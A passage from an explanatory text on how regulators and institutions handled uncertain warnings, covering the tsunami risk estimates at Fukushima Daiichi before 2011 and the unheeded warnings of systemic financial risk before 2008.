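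The FSA's independence from ministers has limits. In 2010 the government took nutrition policy and much of food labelling in England away from it and gave them to departments run by ministers. In January 2013 Irish regulators, not British ones, announced that they had found horse DNA in beefburgers on sale in both countries. The meat posed little danger to health, but the National Audit Office found that the split of responsibilities had caused confusion and that the government had failed to pick up warnings of possible fraud. The FSA later set up a food crime unit to collect intelligence on fraud.

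## The tsunami risk at Fukushima Daiichi, 2002 to 2011

In 2008, engineers at the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), which owned the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant on Japan's Pacific coast, calculated that a tsunami could flood part of the site to a height of 15.7 metres. This was much closer to a forecast than anything available to the scientists who advised on BSE, who had no direct evidence about the danger to people. In March 2011 a tsunami flooded that area to about 15.5 metres. TEPCO had taken no protective measures in response to the calculation, and its regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), had not ordered any.

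### How the water disabled the plant

A reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down because the radioactive material in its fuel keeps decaying. Pumps must remove that heat for days, and most of them need electricity. When a magnitude 9.0 earthquake struck on 11 March 2011, the three reactors then running at Fukushima Daiichi shut down automatically. The earthquake cut every outside power line, and the plant's diesel generators started as designed.

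The main tsunami arrived about fifty minutes after the earthquake. The US National Research Council's *Lessons Learned from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (2014) puts the wave at about 13 metres. The seawater cooling pumps stood only 4 metres above sea level, and the buildings of Units 1 to 4 stood on ground at 10 metres. TEPCO's *Result of the investigation on Tsunami at Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Power Station* gives a water depth of 4 to 5 metres around most of the seaward side of the main buildings. Water poured through doorways, air intakes and cable openings into the basements, which held generators, batteries and switchboards.

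The tsunami caused what engineers call a common mode failure, in which one cause defeats several safeguards at once. It stopped eleven of the twelve diesel generators in service. Acton and Hibbs, two nuclear policy analysts, point out in *Why Fukushima Was Preventable* (2012) that electricity alone would not have saved the reactors, because the tsunami had also wrecked the seawater pumps that carried their heat to the ocean. Three reactor cores melted within about three days, and hydrogen from the overheated fuel blew apart three reactor buildings. About 150,000 people had to leave their homes. Units 5 and 6 survived because one air-cooled generator stayed dry.

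The damage from a tsunami therefore rose in steps. A wave below 4 metres would have done little harm. A wave above 4 metres threatened the pumps, and one above 10 metres threatened almost everything else. If the estimate was a few metres too low, a wave expected to do little harm could cause a meltdown.

### The height estimates

TEPCO and others estimated the tsunami hazard several times. Flood height on land can be higher than wave height at the shore, because water climbs as it runs up a slope. News reports have often confused the two measurements, and so have given both 10 and 15 metres for the same calculation. The following figures come mainly from the National Research Council.

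| Date | Basis of the estimate | Height at Fukushima Daiichi |
|---|---|---|
| 1966 | Wave from the 1960 earthquake in Chile | 3.1 m |
| 2002 | Civil engineers' method | 5.7 m |
| 2007 | Disaster plans of two prefectures | 4.7 to 5.0 m |
| 2008 | Earthquake from the government's 2002 assessment | 8.4 to 10.2 m at the shore, 13.7 to 15.7 m on land |
| 2008 | Model of the Jogan tsunami of 869 | 8.7 to 9.2 m |
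| 2009 | Civil engineers' method with newer seabed and tide data | 6.1 m |
| 2011 | The actual tsunami | about 13 m at the shore, up to 15.5 m on land |

The original figure was the highest water level measured at Onahama, a port to the south, after the Chilean earthquake. In February 2002 a committee of the Japan Society of Civil Engineers published a more sophisticated method. Engineers modelled the faults behind known tsunamis on a computer, varied their position and angle, and kept the worst result. TEPCO applied the method voluntarily, obtained 5.7 metres and raised some of its pumps. It sent the result to NISA. NISA offered no particular comment, according to the *Executive Summary of the Interim Report* (2011) by the cabinet-appointed Investigation Committee on the Accident at the Fukushima Nuclear Power Stations.

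Five months after the engineers' method appeared, the Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion, a government body, reached the much more worrying conclusion that an earthquake of about magnitude 8.2, of a kind that raises unusually large tsunamis, could happen anywhere along the Japan Trench, including the stretch off Fukushima. Three such earthquakes had struck along the trench in about 400 years, or one every 133 years, so it put the chance of another in any thirty years at 20 per cent. Each of the three had broken roughly a quarter of the trench's length, so it expected one on any given stretch about every 530 years, a chance of about 6 per cent in thirty years.

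NISA did respond at first. In 2002 it asked TEPCO to simulate a powerful tsunami at the plant, but TEPCO refused, according to written court evidence from Shuji Kawahara, who led the agency's earthquake safety team (The Japan Times, 2018). TEPCO did not make the calculation until six years later.

The Indian Ocean tsunami of December 2004 revived the question, and NISA officials and several power companies held a study session on it. A paper from August 2006 recorded that a 14-metre tsunami could flood the turbine buildings at Fukushima and knock out power equipment. The Japan Times' *NISA, Tepco knew in '06 of Fukushima tsunami threat* (2012) attributes this account to NISA officials. Although the session did not establish how likely such a wave was, knowing its consequences would have been enough to justify examining the doors and basements.

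In 2008, as part of a wider safety review, TEPCO modelled the tsunami that the government's hypothetical earthquake would cause. The highest estimate, 15.7 metres, was for the southern part of the site. Staff presented the results to senior managers that June. Evidence in later trials showed that they also discussed a sea wall, which would have cost tens of billions of yen and taken about four years to build. In July Sakae Muto, then a senior executive in the nuclear division, decided to have the civil engineers' society study the matter further. The society expected to publish a new method in 2013.

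TEPCO gave the National Research Council three reasons for waiting. The first was that no earthquake near magnitude 8 had struck off Fukushima in recorded history. The second was that neither the society nor government agencies thought a source of large tsunamis lay there. The third was that nobody had settled where the Jogan earthquake of 869 had occurred, so more fieldwork was necessary. The second reason is hard to accept, because the Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion, a government body, had said that an earthquake near magnitude 8 could happen there.

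The study describes TEPCO's lack of urgency about tsunamis as puzzling, because the company was moving quickly on earthquakes. After an earthquake damaged its Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant in 2007, TEPCO gave Fukushima Daiichi a new fire-fighting system and an earthquake-resistant emergency centre, both of which helped in 2011. Its managers had seen an earthquake damage one of their own plants but had never seen a tsunami flood one. The availability heuristic would lead people to behave this way, though the lower cost of the earthquake measures may explain as much.

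Okuyama (2024), in *Staff Perceptions of Tsunami Risk on the Fukushima Coast*, used court records to compare how people inside TEPCO viewed the tsunami risk in 2008 and 2009. The most junior employee he studied was the most worried, and concern fell as rank rose, a case of risk attenuation within a single company. Senior managers received the tsunami estimate but were apparently less convinced by it than the people who had produced it.

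### Why the choice of earthquakes settled the answer

The gap between 5.7 and 15.7 metres came almost entirely from whether the engineers assumed a great earthquake could occur in the trench off Fukushima. Under the civil engineers' method, TEPCO considered tsunamis only where past ones had left reliable traces. The records contained no great earthquake in that part of the trench, so the engineers left it out. For the 2008 calculation, they took a model of the 1896 Meiji-Sanriku earthquake, whose source lay about 200 kilometres to the north, and moved it south to opposite the plant. All the other changes in method between 1966 and 2009 raised the estimate by only 3 metres.

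A Nuclear Engineering International report, *TEPCO rebuts media reports about 2008 tsunami predictions*, quotes the company's defence that it had assumed severe conditions "without reasonable wave source models". Nobody had observed the earthquake assumed in the calculation, but its absence from the records was weak evidence that it could not happen. If a great earthquake strikes a stretch of coast once in a thousand years on average, the chance that four centuries of good records contain none is about two in three.

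There was also evidence from before reliable records began. In 869 the Jogan tsunami flooded the Sendai plain, north of the plant, and left sand far inland. Koji Minoura and colleagues suggested in 2001 that tsunamis on this scale recurred every 800 to 1,100 years. Kenji Satake and colleagues published models of the Jogan earthquake in 2008, and TEPCO used them to calculate waves of about 9 metres at the plant. This was below the level of the main buildings but more than twice the elevation of the pumps, and the water could have risen higher on land.

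The scientific doubt about the tsunami risk was real. The Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion had graded its confidence in its own 2002 forecast as fairly low. TEPCO (2011) reported that its survey had found no Jogan sediment in southern Fukushima. Hardly any Japanese seismologist expected a magnitude 9 earthquake off this coast, although some foreign researchers had argued after 2004 that one could happen at any trench of this type. Nobuo Shuto, the chief architect of the engineers' method, defended it after the disaster. "We just don't know," he told Kageyama and Pritchard (2011) of the Associated Press.

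Shuto's remark is a fair description of the science, but it does not justify a design height of 6 metres. If experts could not say whether a large earthquake was possible off Fukushima, TEPCO needed a margin in case one was, but the company acted as though such an earthquake had been ruled out.

### Okamura's question

In June 2009 a panel of outside experts met at NISA to review TEPCO's report on earthquake safety at the plant. One member was Yukinobu Okamura, a geologist at a government research institute who studied ancient tsunamis. He asked why TEPCO had not mentioned the Jogan earthquake of 869. The company's representative answered that TEPCO had used a more recent earthquake, of magnitude 7.9. According to minutes seen by the German broadcaster DW, he also said there was no record of significant damage from the Jogan earthquake. Okamura replied that it had brought down a castle. He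 called the omission "unacceptable", according to *Japan planned review of tsunami risk, but too late* (Kageyama, 2012).

An official from NISA promised to follow this up. At the next meeting the panel approved the report, and NISA declared the plant safe, according to a press account carried by the Society of Environmental Journalists. In NISA's defence, this stage of the review was about shaking, and TEPCO was to deal with tsunamis in its final report. But TEPCO never submitted the final report. It was officially due in June 2009, and TEPCO decided on its own to postpone it to January 2016. NISA knew the work was late and did not press for it.

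Okamura's objection led TEPCO to tell NISA about its trial calculations in August and September 2009. *TEPCO warned of big tsunami 4 days prior to March 11*, a news report from August 2011, states that the company said a tsunami above 6 metres could reach the plant, and that the NISA official who heard this did not tell it to take precautions. TEPCO gave this figure only orally, and did not give NISA the 15.7-metre result for another eighteen months.

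TEPCO met NISA on 7 March 2011, four days before the disaster. Masaru Kobayashi, who by then headed NISA's earthquake safety section, had called the meeting after hearing about research on the Jogan earthquake. In thirty or forty minutes, TEPCO presented a three-page paper and promised a new assessment of Fukushima by October. Kobayashi told Kageyama that he had never seen the figures before and had asked for a speedy response. Nothing agreed that day could have saved the plant, but Kobayashi's surprise shows how little he had been told of what was discussed at the 2006 session and in the 2009 conversation, though he needed to know it.

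Okamura worked for the state, NISA had chosen him for the panel, and he correctly raised the tsunami danger at the appropriate meeting. Southwood's working party had lacked a specialist who might have challenged its analogy with scrapie. NISA had such a specialist, but its officials could note his objection and carry on because no rule required them to answer it before approving the report.

The Nuclear Safety Commission, a separate body that wrote the guidelines NISA applied, had made a mistake closer to Southwood's. It revised its earthquake guide from 2001 to 2006, and the Investigation Committee found that the subcommittee responsible had no tsunami specialists. The new guide required plants to withstand any tsunami, however rare, that one could "appropriately" expect, but it did not say how to decide what was appropriate.

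### NISA, its ministry and the industry

NISA belonged to the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI), which also promoted nuclear power. METI therefore had a dual mandate, like MAFF, the British agriculture ministry. NISA's officials could expect to spend part of their careers in the offices that promoted new reactors, and they depended on the power companies for much of their technical knowledge.

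Japan's parliament, the Diet, appointed its own commission on the accident, known as NAIIC, which interviewed 1,167 people and reported in July 2012. It called the accident "manmade" and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO. It said the industry captured NISA partly because the agency lacked expertise. The regulators asked companies about their intentions before introducing a rule. NISA told the companies that they need not consider a long loss of all power at their plants, then asked them to write the justification. The commission had to use its legal powers to obtain proof of this.

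The commission found the same dependence in the treatment of tsunamis. Power companies had been improperly involved in developing the civil engineers' method, and NISA adopted it as a standard without checking whether it was valid. A senior NISA official told Acton and Hibbs that the agency had neither commissioned nor reviewed any study of how far a tsunami would run up the slope at Fukushima. The agency also did not amend the plant's licence when TEPCO raised its tsunami estimate from 3.1 to 5.7 metres, even though the pumps stood lower than that.

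According to NAIIC, TEPCO resisted new rules mainly because they could interrupt the running of its reactors and weaken its position in lawsuits. If a company admits that a plant needs a higher wall, opponents can ask a court why it is safe to run the plant before the wall is finished. The power companies lobbied against binding rules on severe accidents through their trade federation. TEPCO conceded part of this in October 2012, when it said it had felt a "latent fear" that it would have to shut the plant until new measures were ready, according to Yahoo News' *Fukushima operator admits downplaying tsunami risk* (2012).

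Fear of public doubt had a similar effect on the regulators. They had told people for decades that nuclear plants were safe, and any major improvement implied that the plants had not been safe enough before. The Investigation Committee called it a paradox that efforts to improve safety meet hostility for this reason. British officials had kept quiet about BSE to prevent an overreaction, but in Japan the same wish also discouraged the safety improvements themselves.

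NISA was poorly insulated from the industry and from the ministry above it, but well insulated from the public. It published nothing about its discussions of the plant's tsunami defences and, according to NAIIC, kept no records of them. A local mayor or a rival engineer could not have known that officials were discussing a 14-metre wave. Publishing the discussions would have made it much harder to leave the question open for nine years, though it would not have guaranteed action and might have caused the alarm that officials feared.

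Some of NAIIC's language is stronger than its evidence on tsunamis warrants. "Collusion" suggests a shared plan, but much of the record shows delay, deference and poor note-taking. The commission also thought the earthquake might have damaged Unit 1 before the tsunami arrived, which most other investigators have doubted. But its finding on the regulators' independence does not depend on a shared plan or on earthquake damage, and both the cabinet's inquiry and Acton and Hibbs reached much the same conclusion.

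### What protection was worth

The break-even rule, which compares the cost of a precaution with the loss it would prevent, shows how unlikely a disaster had to be before TEPCO could reasonably ignore it. The Japanese government estimated in 2016 that the accident would cost 21.5 trillion yen for compensation, decontamination and dismantling, and raised the figure to 23.4 trillion in 2023. TEPCO's staff had put the sea wall at tens of billions of yen. For illustration, take 50 billion yen for the wall, 21.5 trillion for the accident and thirty more years of operation. If the wall would have worked fully, the break-even probability per year is

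50 billion ÷ (21.5 trillion × 30) ≈ 1 in 13,000

The government's 2002 assessment implied an earthquake off Fukushima about once in 530 years. That is about twenty-four times as likely as a disastrous tsunami had to be for the wall to be worth building.

Several assumptions favour the wall, however. If it had an even chance of working, the break-even risk rises to about 1 in 6,500 a year, and if it had one chance in ten, to about 1 in 1,300. The government's forecast might also have been wrong. Someone who gave it only a one-in-ten chance of being right about Fukushima, and saw no other source of danger, would have put the risk at about 1 in 5,300 a year. The wall would then have needed about a 40 per cent chance of working to pay for itself. TEPCO's engineers had also searched for the worst version of the earthquake, so a typical one would have produced a smaller wave.

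The cost of a shutdown affects the calculation more than doubts about whether the wall would work. Suppose that admitting the danger had forced TEPCO to close the plant for several years, at a hypothetical cost of 450 billion yen. The precaution would then cost ten times as much, and even a perfect wall would be worth building only if the annual chance of the tsunami were above about 1 in 1,300. That makes the decision fairly close for someone who doubted the government's forecast. TEPCO would have borne the whole cost of the shutdown, whereas taxpayers and other power companies helped to pay for the accident. NISA did not correct for that difference, as a regulator is supposed to do.

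Cheaper measures avoid most of these difficulties. The National Research Council lists several that would have disturbed the plant much less than a new wall, including sealed entrances, higher switchboards and spare generators uphill. If such a package had cost 5 billion yen (also an invented figure) and had only a one in five chance of preventing the disaster, it would have been worth the money at any annual risk above about 1 in 26,000. TEPCO could have installed much of it while the geologists were still arguing, and the failure to do even this is the strongest evidence that TEPCO and NISA underweighted the risk.

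### Onagawa and Tokai No. 2

Two other plants on the same coast withstood the tsunami. Tohoku Electric Power Company's Onagawa plant was only about 80 kilometres from the epicentre, and the wave there also reached 13 metres. The main site stood at 14.8 metres and remained just above the wave even after the earthquake lowered the land by about a metre. Water still entered one basement through another route and disabled two generators. One outside power line survived, and all three reactors were cold and stable within half a day.

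Tohoku Electric's early estimate of the tsunami had been about 3 metres, much like TEPCO's, but the company chose high ground anyway. Yanosuke Hirai, a former vice-president who sat on its planning committee in the 1960s, knew the history of the Jogan tsunami and argued stubbornly for a site at about 15 metres. At Fukushima Daiichi, TEPCO had dug a bluff about 35 metres high down to 10, which brought the foundations closer to bedrock and made it cheaper to pump seawater. Both decisions were reasonable on the official estimates. Hirai trusted those estimates less, a judgement that cannot easily be written into a rule.

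Regulators can learn a better lesson from Tokai No. 2, a plant south of Fukushima. Its owner, the Japan Atomic Power Company, decided to build a higher wall around the seawater pumps after the government of Ibaraki Prefecture published a new tsunami estimate in 2007. The wall was up by March 2011, but workers had not finished sealing the openings for pipes. A 5.4-metre wave flooded one of the two pump pits, so the plant lost one of its three diesel generators. The sealed pit stayed dry, and the other two generators kept running. Acton and Hibbs think the plant would almost certainly have lost all three without this unfinished work.

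TEPCO had also looked at the prefectures' estimates, but it did nothing because they were lower than its own figure of 5.7 metres. The comparison is somewhat unfair to TEPCO, because the tsunami at Tokai was less than half as high as at Fukushima, where similar work might have failed. But it does show that a company could act on an outside estimate without waiting for NISA or scientific agreement, and that an incomplete precaution could be worth having.

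### Whether the accident was preventable

Acton and Hibbs argue that TEPCO and NISA could have prevented the accident by following international practice. After a storm flooded part of the Blayais nuclear plant in France in 1999, European operators improved their defences against extreme events, and the Japanese industry knew about this. International guidance also called for operators to look for evidence of disasters that happen as rarely as once in ten thousand years. Acton and Hibbs say only that better methods "might" have revealed the danger, but they are more confident that watertight rooms and generators on higher ground would have saved the plant.

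The National Research Council is more cautious. It accepts that modest measures might have reduced the flooding and given the operators more time, but says they might not have been enough. A wall that took four years to build would also have come too late if TEPCO had ordered it in the summer of 2008, but it could have been ready by March 2011 if TEPCO had run the simulation when NISA asked for it in 2002.

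In June 2022, Japan's Supreme Court ruled by three votes to one that the state was not liable in four compensation lawsuits brought by about 3,700 people. The majority reasoned that if the minister had ordered TEPCO to act on the 2002 assessment, the company would probably have built a wall designed for the calculated tsunami, and that this wall would probably not have kept the water out. The real earthquake was far larger than the one in the calculation, and water came over the eastern side of the site as well as from the south-east, where the calculated wave was highest.

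Justice Mamoru Miura dissented. He thought that the state could also have required watertight doors and rooms, since nobody could be sure that a wall would hold, and that these would probably have prevented the disaster. The majority assumed that a competent regulator would have ordered only a wall because that was normal practice at the time, but that practice was part of what had gone wrong. Even if the majority was right that a wall would have failed against this particular wave, TEPCO may still have been unreasonable to do without one.

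Other courts have disagreed about whether the executives were liable. In July 2022 the Tokyo District Court ordered four of them to pay TEPCO 13.3 trillion yen, in a case brought by shareholders. It found that the government's assessment was reliable enough to require action and that TEPCO could have made key rooms watertight in about two years. In June 2025 the Tokyo High Court overturned the order, holding that the executives did not have enough reason to foresee a tsunami of this size. The shareholders said they would appeal.

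The criminal case had ended three months earlier, in March 2025, when the Supreme Court upheld the acquittal of Muto and another former vice-president, Ichiro Takekuro, on charges of professional negligence. The former chairman, Tsunehisa Katsumata, had died the previous October. The prosecution had argued that the three men should have stopped the reactors until the defences were ready, but the courts did not think the evidence from 2008 had been strong enough to require such a drastic step.

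These judgments are compatible with a finding that the tsunami risk was underweighted. A criminal court asks whether individuals had a legal duty to stop a plant, and a court hearing a claim against the state asks whether the missing order would have prevented the harm. Neither has to decide whether an uncertain warning justified spending a few billion yen and installing waterproof doors. The evidence available from 2008 was enough to justify those measures. Several people at TEPCO and NISA knew what a high wave would do, and a government body had said that one was possible, but they waited for a degree of proof that geologists could not provide in time.

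### The Nuclear Regulation Authority

In September 2012 Japan replaced both NISA and the Nuclear Safety Commission with the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA). The prime minister appoints its five commissioners with the consent of the Diet. The NRA is attached to the environment ministry instead of METI and holds its main meetings in public. Under the rules it issued in 2013, older plants must meet new standards before they restart, and operators must prepare for severe accidents. These rules corrected the weakness that had allowed TEPCO to put off its tsunami review for years.

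The NRA's hardest decision so far concerned Tsuruga No. 2, a reactor on the Sea of Japan owned by the same company as Tokai No. 2. Geologists suspected that an active fault ran beneath it. In 2020 the NRA learned that the company had rewritten descriptions of rock samples in documents it had submitted, and it later suspended the review. In November 2024 the NRA refused permission to restart a reactor for the first time, because the company could not rule out an active fault under the building. The NRA required the company to resolve the scientific doubt, whereas NISA had accepted doubt as a reason for delay. But the reactor was shut down throughout the nine years between the company's application and the refusal, so the NRA could take its time.

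The NRA did less well at the Hamaoka plant, where the Chubu Electric Power Company had spent heavily on a sea wall after 2011. In January 2026 the company admitted that it might have chosen its earthquake data improperly, in a way that understated the shaking the reactors could face. It had told the NRA that it generated a set of simulated earthquakes and used the one closest to the average, but staff had selected the set or the result to suit themselves. The NRA stopped its review and called the conduct a fabrication of safety data. Although the NRA was independent, it still depended on the industry for information, and its reviewers had already broadly accepted the company's figures and began to investigate only after a tip-off.

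The NRA has also moved closer to METI at times. In 2022 NRA staff privately discussed longer reactor lifetimes with METI officials before the commissioners had considered the matter. The following February the commissioners approved the new system by four votes to one, an unusual split for them. Akira Ishiwatari, a geologist, voted against it because he said it did not make reactors any safer. He gave his reasons in a public meeting, whereas Okamura's 2009 objection stayed in the minutes of a working group until reporters went looking for it after the disaster.

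## Systemic risk in finance before 2008

At Fukushima, a few engineers had calculated how high the water could rise and which buildings it would reach. The danger that built up in the world's banks before 2008 was harder to see because much of it lay in the connections between firms. Economists call it systemic risk, the risk that trouble at some financial firms will spread until the financial system can no longer lend or make payments reliably. American house prices peaked in 2006. By the autumn of 2008, the losses that followed had ruined mortgage lenders, investment funds and several of the world's largest banks, and governments were spending huge sums to keep others open.

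### How mortgage losses spread

A bank buys most of its assets with borrowed money. Suppose it owns £100 billion of loans and securities and owes £95 billion. The £5 billion difference is its capital, which belongs to the shareholders and absorbs losses. If the assets lose 5 per cent of their value, the capital is gone. Several large investment banks had less capital than this in 2007, about 3 or 4 per cent of their assets.

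Much of the borrowing was also short-term. Banks held mortgage securities that would take decades to pay off, and financed them with loans they had to renew every few weeks or even every night. A lender who hears a bad rumour has little reason to wait to find out whether it is true, because lenders who withdraw early get their money back. A bank can therefore run out of cash within days even if its assets would eventually cover its debts.

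To make a mortgage security, a bank pooled thousands of home loans and sold investors the right to the repayments, divided into layers. Holders of the bottom layer took the first losses, and holders of the top layer lost money only if a large share of the borrowers defaulted. The safety of the top layer depended on whether borrowers would default for separate reasons or for a common one. Suppose a pool has 100 loans, each with a 5 per cent chance of default, and the top layer loses money only if more than 20 default. If the defaults are independent, the chance of the top layer losing money is about one in fifty million. Suppose instead that house prices fall across the country one time in ten, and that each borrower then has a 32 per cent chance of defaulting, against 2 per cent otherwise. Each loan's average chance of default is still 5 per cent, but the top layer now loses money about one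 time in ten. Records from years of rising prices could not show which assumption was right.

Forced sales spread the losses. If a bank with £100 billion of assets and £5 billion of capital loses 1 per cent of its assets, it has £99 billion of assets and £4 billion of capital. To return to its original ratio of twenty to one, it has to shrink to £80 billion, so it sells £19 billion of assets after losing £1 billion. One bank can do this without much effect on the market, but when dozens of banks own similar securities and all try to sell them, prices fall again and the new losses force more sales.

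### Why each bank looked safe

A supervisor who examined one bank at a time could approve of almost everything it did. The bank had sold many of its mortgages, which seemed to move the risk elsewhere, and had insured others against default. If prices fell, it planned to sell assets and reduce its debts, which is sensible for one bank but disastrous when all banks do it. Its risk models estimated possible losses from recent price movements, so a few calm years made its holdings look safer and encouraged it to borrow more.

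Much of the risk had stayed with firms closely tied to the main banks and had not moved as far as supervisors thought, according to a post-crisis analysis by staff of the International Monetary Fund (IMF). The analysis appears in the IMF Independent Evaluation Office's *IMF Performance in the Run-Up to the Financial and Economic Crisis* (2011). The staff also concluded that a lightly regulated "shadow banking system" in the United States, made up of nonbank firms that borrowed and lent like banks, had grown as large as the formal banking system. A supervisor could have detected this only by adding up the positions of many firms, including some that no bank supervisor oversaw.

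### Born's questions about derivatives

Brooksley Born chaired the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), a small American regulator, from 1996 to 1999. She was concerned about derivatives, contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or whether a company repays its debts. Banks traded most of them privately, so no regulator knew how much any firm stood to lose or to whom. In May 1998 the CFTC published questions about whether this market needed more disclosure, better record-keeping or other safeguards.

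Treasury Secretary Robert Rubin, Federal Reserve Chairman Alan Greenspan and Securities and Exchange Commission Chairman Arthur Levitt objected publicly the same day. They argued that the inquiry cast doubt on whether existing contracts were legal. American law required futures to trade on exchanges, and the CFTC seemed to suggest that some private contracts might be futures. If a court had agreed, contracts worth trillions of dollars could have become unenforceable. The three officials asked Congress to stop her.

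That September a hedge fund called Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM) nearly collapsed. It had started the year with less than $5 billion of capital, more than $100 billion of debt, and derivatives on over $1 trillion of underlying assets. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York persuaded fourteen banks to put in $3.6 billion because it feared the effects of the fund having to sell everything at once. The fund's lenders had not known how much it had borrowed from others, which was the kind of information Born had asked about. In October Congress nevertheless barred the CFTC from making new rules on private derivatives for several months. Born left in 1999, and a law of December 2000 removed most of these contracts from the agency's authority.

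Born did not predict the crisis of 2008. Credit default swaps, which insure lenders against default, were a tiny market in 1998, and her questions were not about mortgages. But by 2008 the insurer AIG had sold so many of these contracts on mortgage securities that the US government had to lend it $85 billion. The legal worry about her inquiry was reasonable, but Congress could have addressed it by declaring existing contracts valid. By also halting her inquiry, it left regulators without information that would have been easy to collect. Levitt said in 2009 that he and his colleagues should have listened to her.

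### Rajan at Jackson Hole

In August 2005 central bankers gathered in Jackson Hole, Wyoming, for the Federal Reserve's annual conference, which that year celebrated Greenspan's career. Raghuram Rajan, then the IMF's chief economist, presented a paper on whether financial development had made the world riskier. He had expected to conclude that it had not.

Rajan argued that fund managers' pay encouraged them to take risks, because they earned large bonuses in good years but did not have to pay them back in bad ones. They could improve their results by selling insurance against rare disasters, for example, and for years the premiums would look like the result of skill. They also had reason to copy each other, since a manager is less likely to be blamed for losses that everyone else shares. Low interest rates made safe investments less attractive, which strengthened both incentives. Banks kept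 some of the resulting risk on their own books, so a loss of confidence could stop them lending to each other and cause a full-blown liquidity crisis. Rajan wanted closer supervision, and said that policymakers should prepare for a downturn that was unlikely but would be very damaging.

Lawrence Summers, a former Treasury secretary, called the paper's premise "slightly Luddite". The IMF posted the speech on its website and Rajan repeated its argument elsewhere, but the IMF Independent Evaluation Office found that the speech changed neither the IMF's work programme nor its main publications. Some staff thought that other departments resented Rajan's taking the lead on finance, but the explanation the evaluators heard most often was that colleagues considered his scenario improbable. This did not answer Rajan's argument, which accepted that the scenario was improbable and rested on the size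 of the loss if it occurred.

### The warnings from Basel

In 2002 Claudio Borio and Philip Lowe, economists at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), a bank in Basel owned by central banks, looked for signs that had preceded past banking crises. They found that credit growing much faster than the economy, together with property or share prices far above their trend, was a useful warning, even when inflation was low. The following year Borio and his colleague William White argued at a conference of central bankers in Jackson Hole that success against inflation could itself encourage lending booms, because central banks would see no reason to raise interest rates while debts piled up. They wanted monetary policy and bank regulation to restrain booms before they collapsed.

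Most central bankers, Greenspan among them, thought that nobody could identify a bubble reliably, and that raising interest rates enough to burst one would put people out of work. They preferred to cut rates after a crash, as the Federal Reserve did after technology shares collapsed in 2000. These were serious objections to raising interest rates, but they were weaker objections to requiring banks to hold more capital during a boom, because that would have done much less damage if the boom turned out to be harmless.

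Golub, Kaya and Reay asked on the economics website VoxEU why the Federal Reserve did not act on warnings like these. They searched the Fed's public documents and found very few about systemic risk. Only 12 of the 14,253 documents from 1998 to 2008 mentioned LTCM, the fund whose near-collapse the Fed had managed. The count would not include confidential supervisory work, but it is still surprising that the Fed published so little about the episode.

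The BIS could not force anyone to follow its advice, which was sometimes wrong. In June 2011 it wrongly called for tighter monetary policy around the world to contain inflation and financial risks, when unemployment was high and inflation in most rich countries was about to fall. Its economists' method was good at spotting the kind of boom that preceded 2008, but a central bank that followed all their advice would also have imposed some unnecessary restraint in other years.

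### The IMF's optimism

The IMF's Independent Evaluation Office, which works separately from the Fund's management, assessed the Fund's performance between 2004 and 2007. Its evaluators examined public and internal documents, interviewed officials and staff, and held workshops. They covered 39 countries and the European Union. They looked for findings that several independent sources supported, and discarded unusual views unless they found more evidence for them. They openly used hindsight because they wanted to draw lessons more than to assign blame. White, who had given some of the earlier warnings, was on their advisory group.

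The evaluators found that the IMF had mentioned many of the relevant dangers, mainly in its *Global Financial Stability Report*, but had put them under optimistic headlines and had not estimated the damage they could do. In April 2007 its main economic forecast stated that growth would stay strong and that the risks had declined since the previous autumn. That year the IMF's report on the United States called the main banks sound and praised regulators for leaving markets free to innovate. IMF staff also told Germany and Canada that their banks were less profitable than they should be. The Fund wanted these countries to remove some features that later helped to protect them.

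Iceland was the most extreme case. Its banks had grown from about the size of its economy in 2003 to almost ten times that size. An IMF board member remarked that the country was essentially functioning as a hedge fund. IMF staff called Iceland's prospects "enviable" in their 2007 report, and the Fund then left the country without a mission chief for about six months. An internal task force had just cited the IMF's work on Iceland as an example of good financial analysis. Iceland's three large banks all failed in October 2008.

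IMF economists did warn repeatedly that foreigners might stop financing America's trade deficit and that the dollar would crash. According to an article for the Institute for New Economic Thinking, many eminent economists predicted this crisis, and their warnings distracted attention from the one that was coming. The dollar instead rose in 2008, as frightened investors bought it for safety. In 2006 a team of IMF financial specialists connected the two subjects, but nobody followed up their paper. They wrote that banks held a great deal of mortgage debt, that nobody knew where the risk had ended up, and that losses could spread from one institution to another.

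The Fund's division of work made such connections less likely. Separate departments studied the world economy, individual countries and financial markets, and shared drafts too late to change much. Almost half of the country-department economists who answered a survey said they seldom or never used the *Global Financial Stability Report*. Since 2001 the IMF had also run a regular exercise to identify countries at risk of a crisis, but only for emerging economies. In 2003 and 2004, some senior staff and board members proposed adding rich countries. Others later recalled that it would have been uncomfortable to tell those governments. In 2009 staff applied a new version to data from 2006, and it marked the United States, Britain and Iceland as high risks, but the staff had designed that version knowing what had happened.

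The IMF's Independent Evaluation Office attributed much of the failure to groupthink among economists with similar training, who believed that markets would discipline banks and that crises happened in poorer countries. Staff also deferred to the large central banks, which had more data and many more economists. Several senior staff members said that strong dissent could ruin a career, and one said it was impossible to speak frankly to governments that owned the institution. The evaluators found little overt political pressure over the United States, although some other large countries had pressed staff to soften their criticism. They thought staff had mostly censored themselves. But the US government had repeatedly refused a full IMF assessment of its financial system.

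The IMF staff accepted the main conclusion but disputed parts of the explanation. They argued that "groupthink" describes the failure as much as it explains it. In their view, staff had considered contrary opinions but wrongly judged them weaker than the mainstream evidence. They pointed out that most financial experts of every background had missed the crisis, while the people the evaluators praised for foresight were largely economists with doctorates from American and British universities, so hiring a more varied staff might not have helped. They also warned that an institution rewarded for mentioning risks would produce long lists of them, and that governments would stop listening.

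The objection about false alarms is a good one, and governments had already complained to the evaluators about unprioritized "laundry lists" of risks. The staff were less convincing when they blamed missing data. They did lack information on banks' hidden exposures that would have helped, but in April 2008 the IMF estimated, without any new data, that losses could reach $1 trillion. Senior officials in some rich countries called that figure alarmist.

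### Inside the Federal Reserve

The Federal Open Market Committee, which sets American interest rates, publishes full transcripts of its meetings after five years. *Why the Federal Reserve Failed to See the Financial Crisis of 2008*, a working paper by three sociologists, applies topic modelling to the transcripts from 2000 to 2008 to study how members understood events. A topic model is a program that finds groups of words that tend to occur together, such as "mortgage", "borrower" and "foreclosure", and estimates how much of each text uses each group. It can therefore show whether people who talked about housing also talked about the securities that banks built from mortgages.

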